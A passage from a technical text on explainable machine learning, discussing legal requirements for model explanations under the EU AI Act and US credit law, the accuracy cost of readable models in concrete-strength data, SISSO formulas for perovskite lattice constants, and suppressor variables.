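Under the EU's AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems "to enable deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately" (quoted by Haufe and colleagues). High-risk systems include safety components in the electricity supply, but would not normally include a model that a laboratory uses to choose its next alloy. The quoted wording doesn't mention feature attribution or require anyone to test an explanation.

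Haufe and colleagues also discuss a preliminary explainability standard from the German standards institute DIN, and assessment guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. They find that these are fairly abstract and lack concrete rules for using explanation methods.

US credit law is stricter about the explanation itself. A lender that turns down a loan application must state its principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that these must reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. But the law doesn't specify how to measure that. When they examined a selection procedure that a US bank had proposed, the legal setting justified only some of the choices in it. Of all these rules, only the credit rules require a correct explanation, and none prescribes a test for it. An engineering team that wants such a test has to specify it,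 for instance in a contract or an internal validation plan.

### Simpler models

A team could also avoid post-hoc explanation by using a model that people can read directly. Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2023) tested how much accuracy is lost this way on nine datasets, including one on concrete strength. For each data split, they generated half a million candidate features by multiplying powers and logarithms of the original features. They then fitted a straight line to the best candidate and compared it with a random forest and a neural network.

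The table gives the median error as a fraction of the standard deviation of the measurements, so always predicting the average would score 1:

| Test | Straight line | Forest and network | Splits where the forest and network did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% |
| Whole clusters of similar rows left out | 0.81 | 0.77 | 60% |

The simple models' errors were twice as large as the complex models' on familiar kinds of data, but only slightly larger on unfamiliar data, mainly because the complex models had become much worse. The errors on unfamiliar data, 0.81 and 0.77, correspond to an $R^2$ of only about 0.34 and 0.41. The team used default settings for the forest and the network, so tuned models might have done better.

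Readable features can still mislead. The best one for concrete contained water, cement and aggregate but no slag, fly ash or superplasticiser. The form of the feature is enough to explain why the search left these three ingredients out. The feature is a product, and many mixes in Yeh's dataset contain none of the three. If the product included slag, it would be zero for every mix without slag, and the model would predict the same strength for all of those mixes. The team instead took the omission as a sign that the missing ingredients matter less.

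*Unveiling the Core of Materials Properties via SISSO and Sensitivity Analysis* (Foppa and Scheffler, 2026) uses a more elaborate search. SISSO builds a huge number of formulas from physical quantities and selects a few that together fit the target well. The target was the lattice constant, the size of a crystal's repeating unit, for 4,583 perovskites. SISSO found a formula that uses nine of the 23 candidate features and reaches an $R^2$ of 0.853 on test data, with a typical error of 0.051 Å.

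To rank the nine, Foppa and Scheffler multiply the formula's derivative with respect to each feature by that feature's standard deviation $s_i$:

$$E_i = s_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The nuclear charge of the A atom, one of the three metal atoms in the formula, had the largest average effect, at 0.085 Å. The paper reports that SHAP gives a similar ranking, with two radii swapped. The listed SHAP values don't fully match that description, because another radius ranks third by SHAP but eighth by the derivative measure.

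They say the derivatives have an advantage over SHAP because they are calculated only from actual compounds, without artificial inputs. This avoids extreme predictions for impossible materials. But the derivative for nuclear charge still describes a change in charge with all the orbital radii held fixed, whereas replacing one element with another also changes at least one radius.

The formula isn't unique either. The second-best formula fitted the training data as well as the best one, to the published precision, but it used a radius of the neutral atom instead of the corresponding radius of the ion. The two radii had similar effects in their formulas. The analysis makes this substitution easy to see, but it can't show which radius, if either, determines the size of the crystal.

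A more basic objection, from Haufe and colleagues, is that simple models can also give weight to suppressor variables. The exact strain model, $r - d$, is very simple, but it gives the drift channel as much weight as the strain reading. Models that add up a separate curve for each feature have the same problem. Keeping only a few features leaves fewer weights to investigate, but any of them could still belong to a suppressor.
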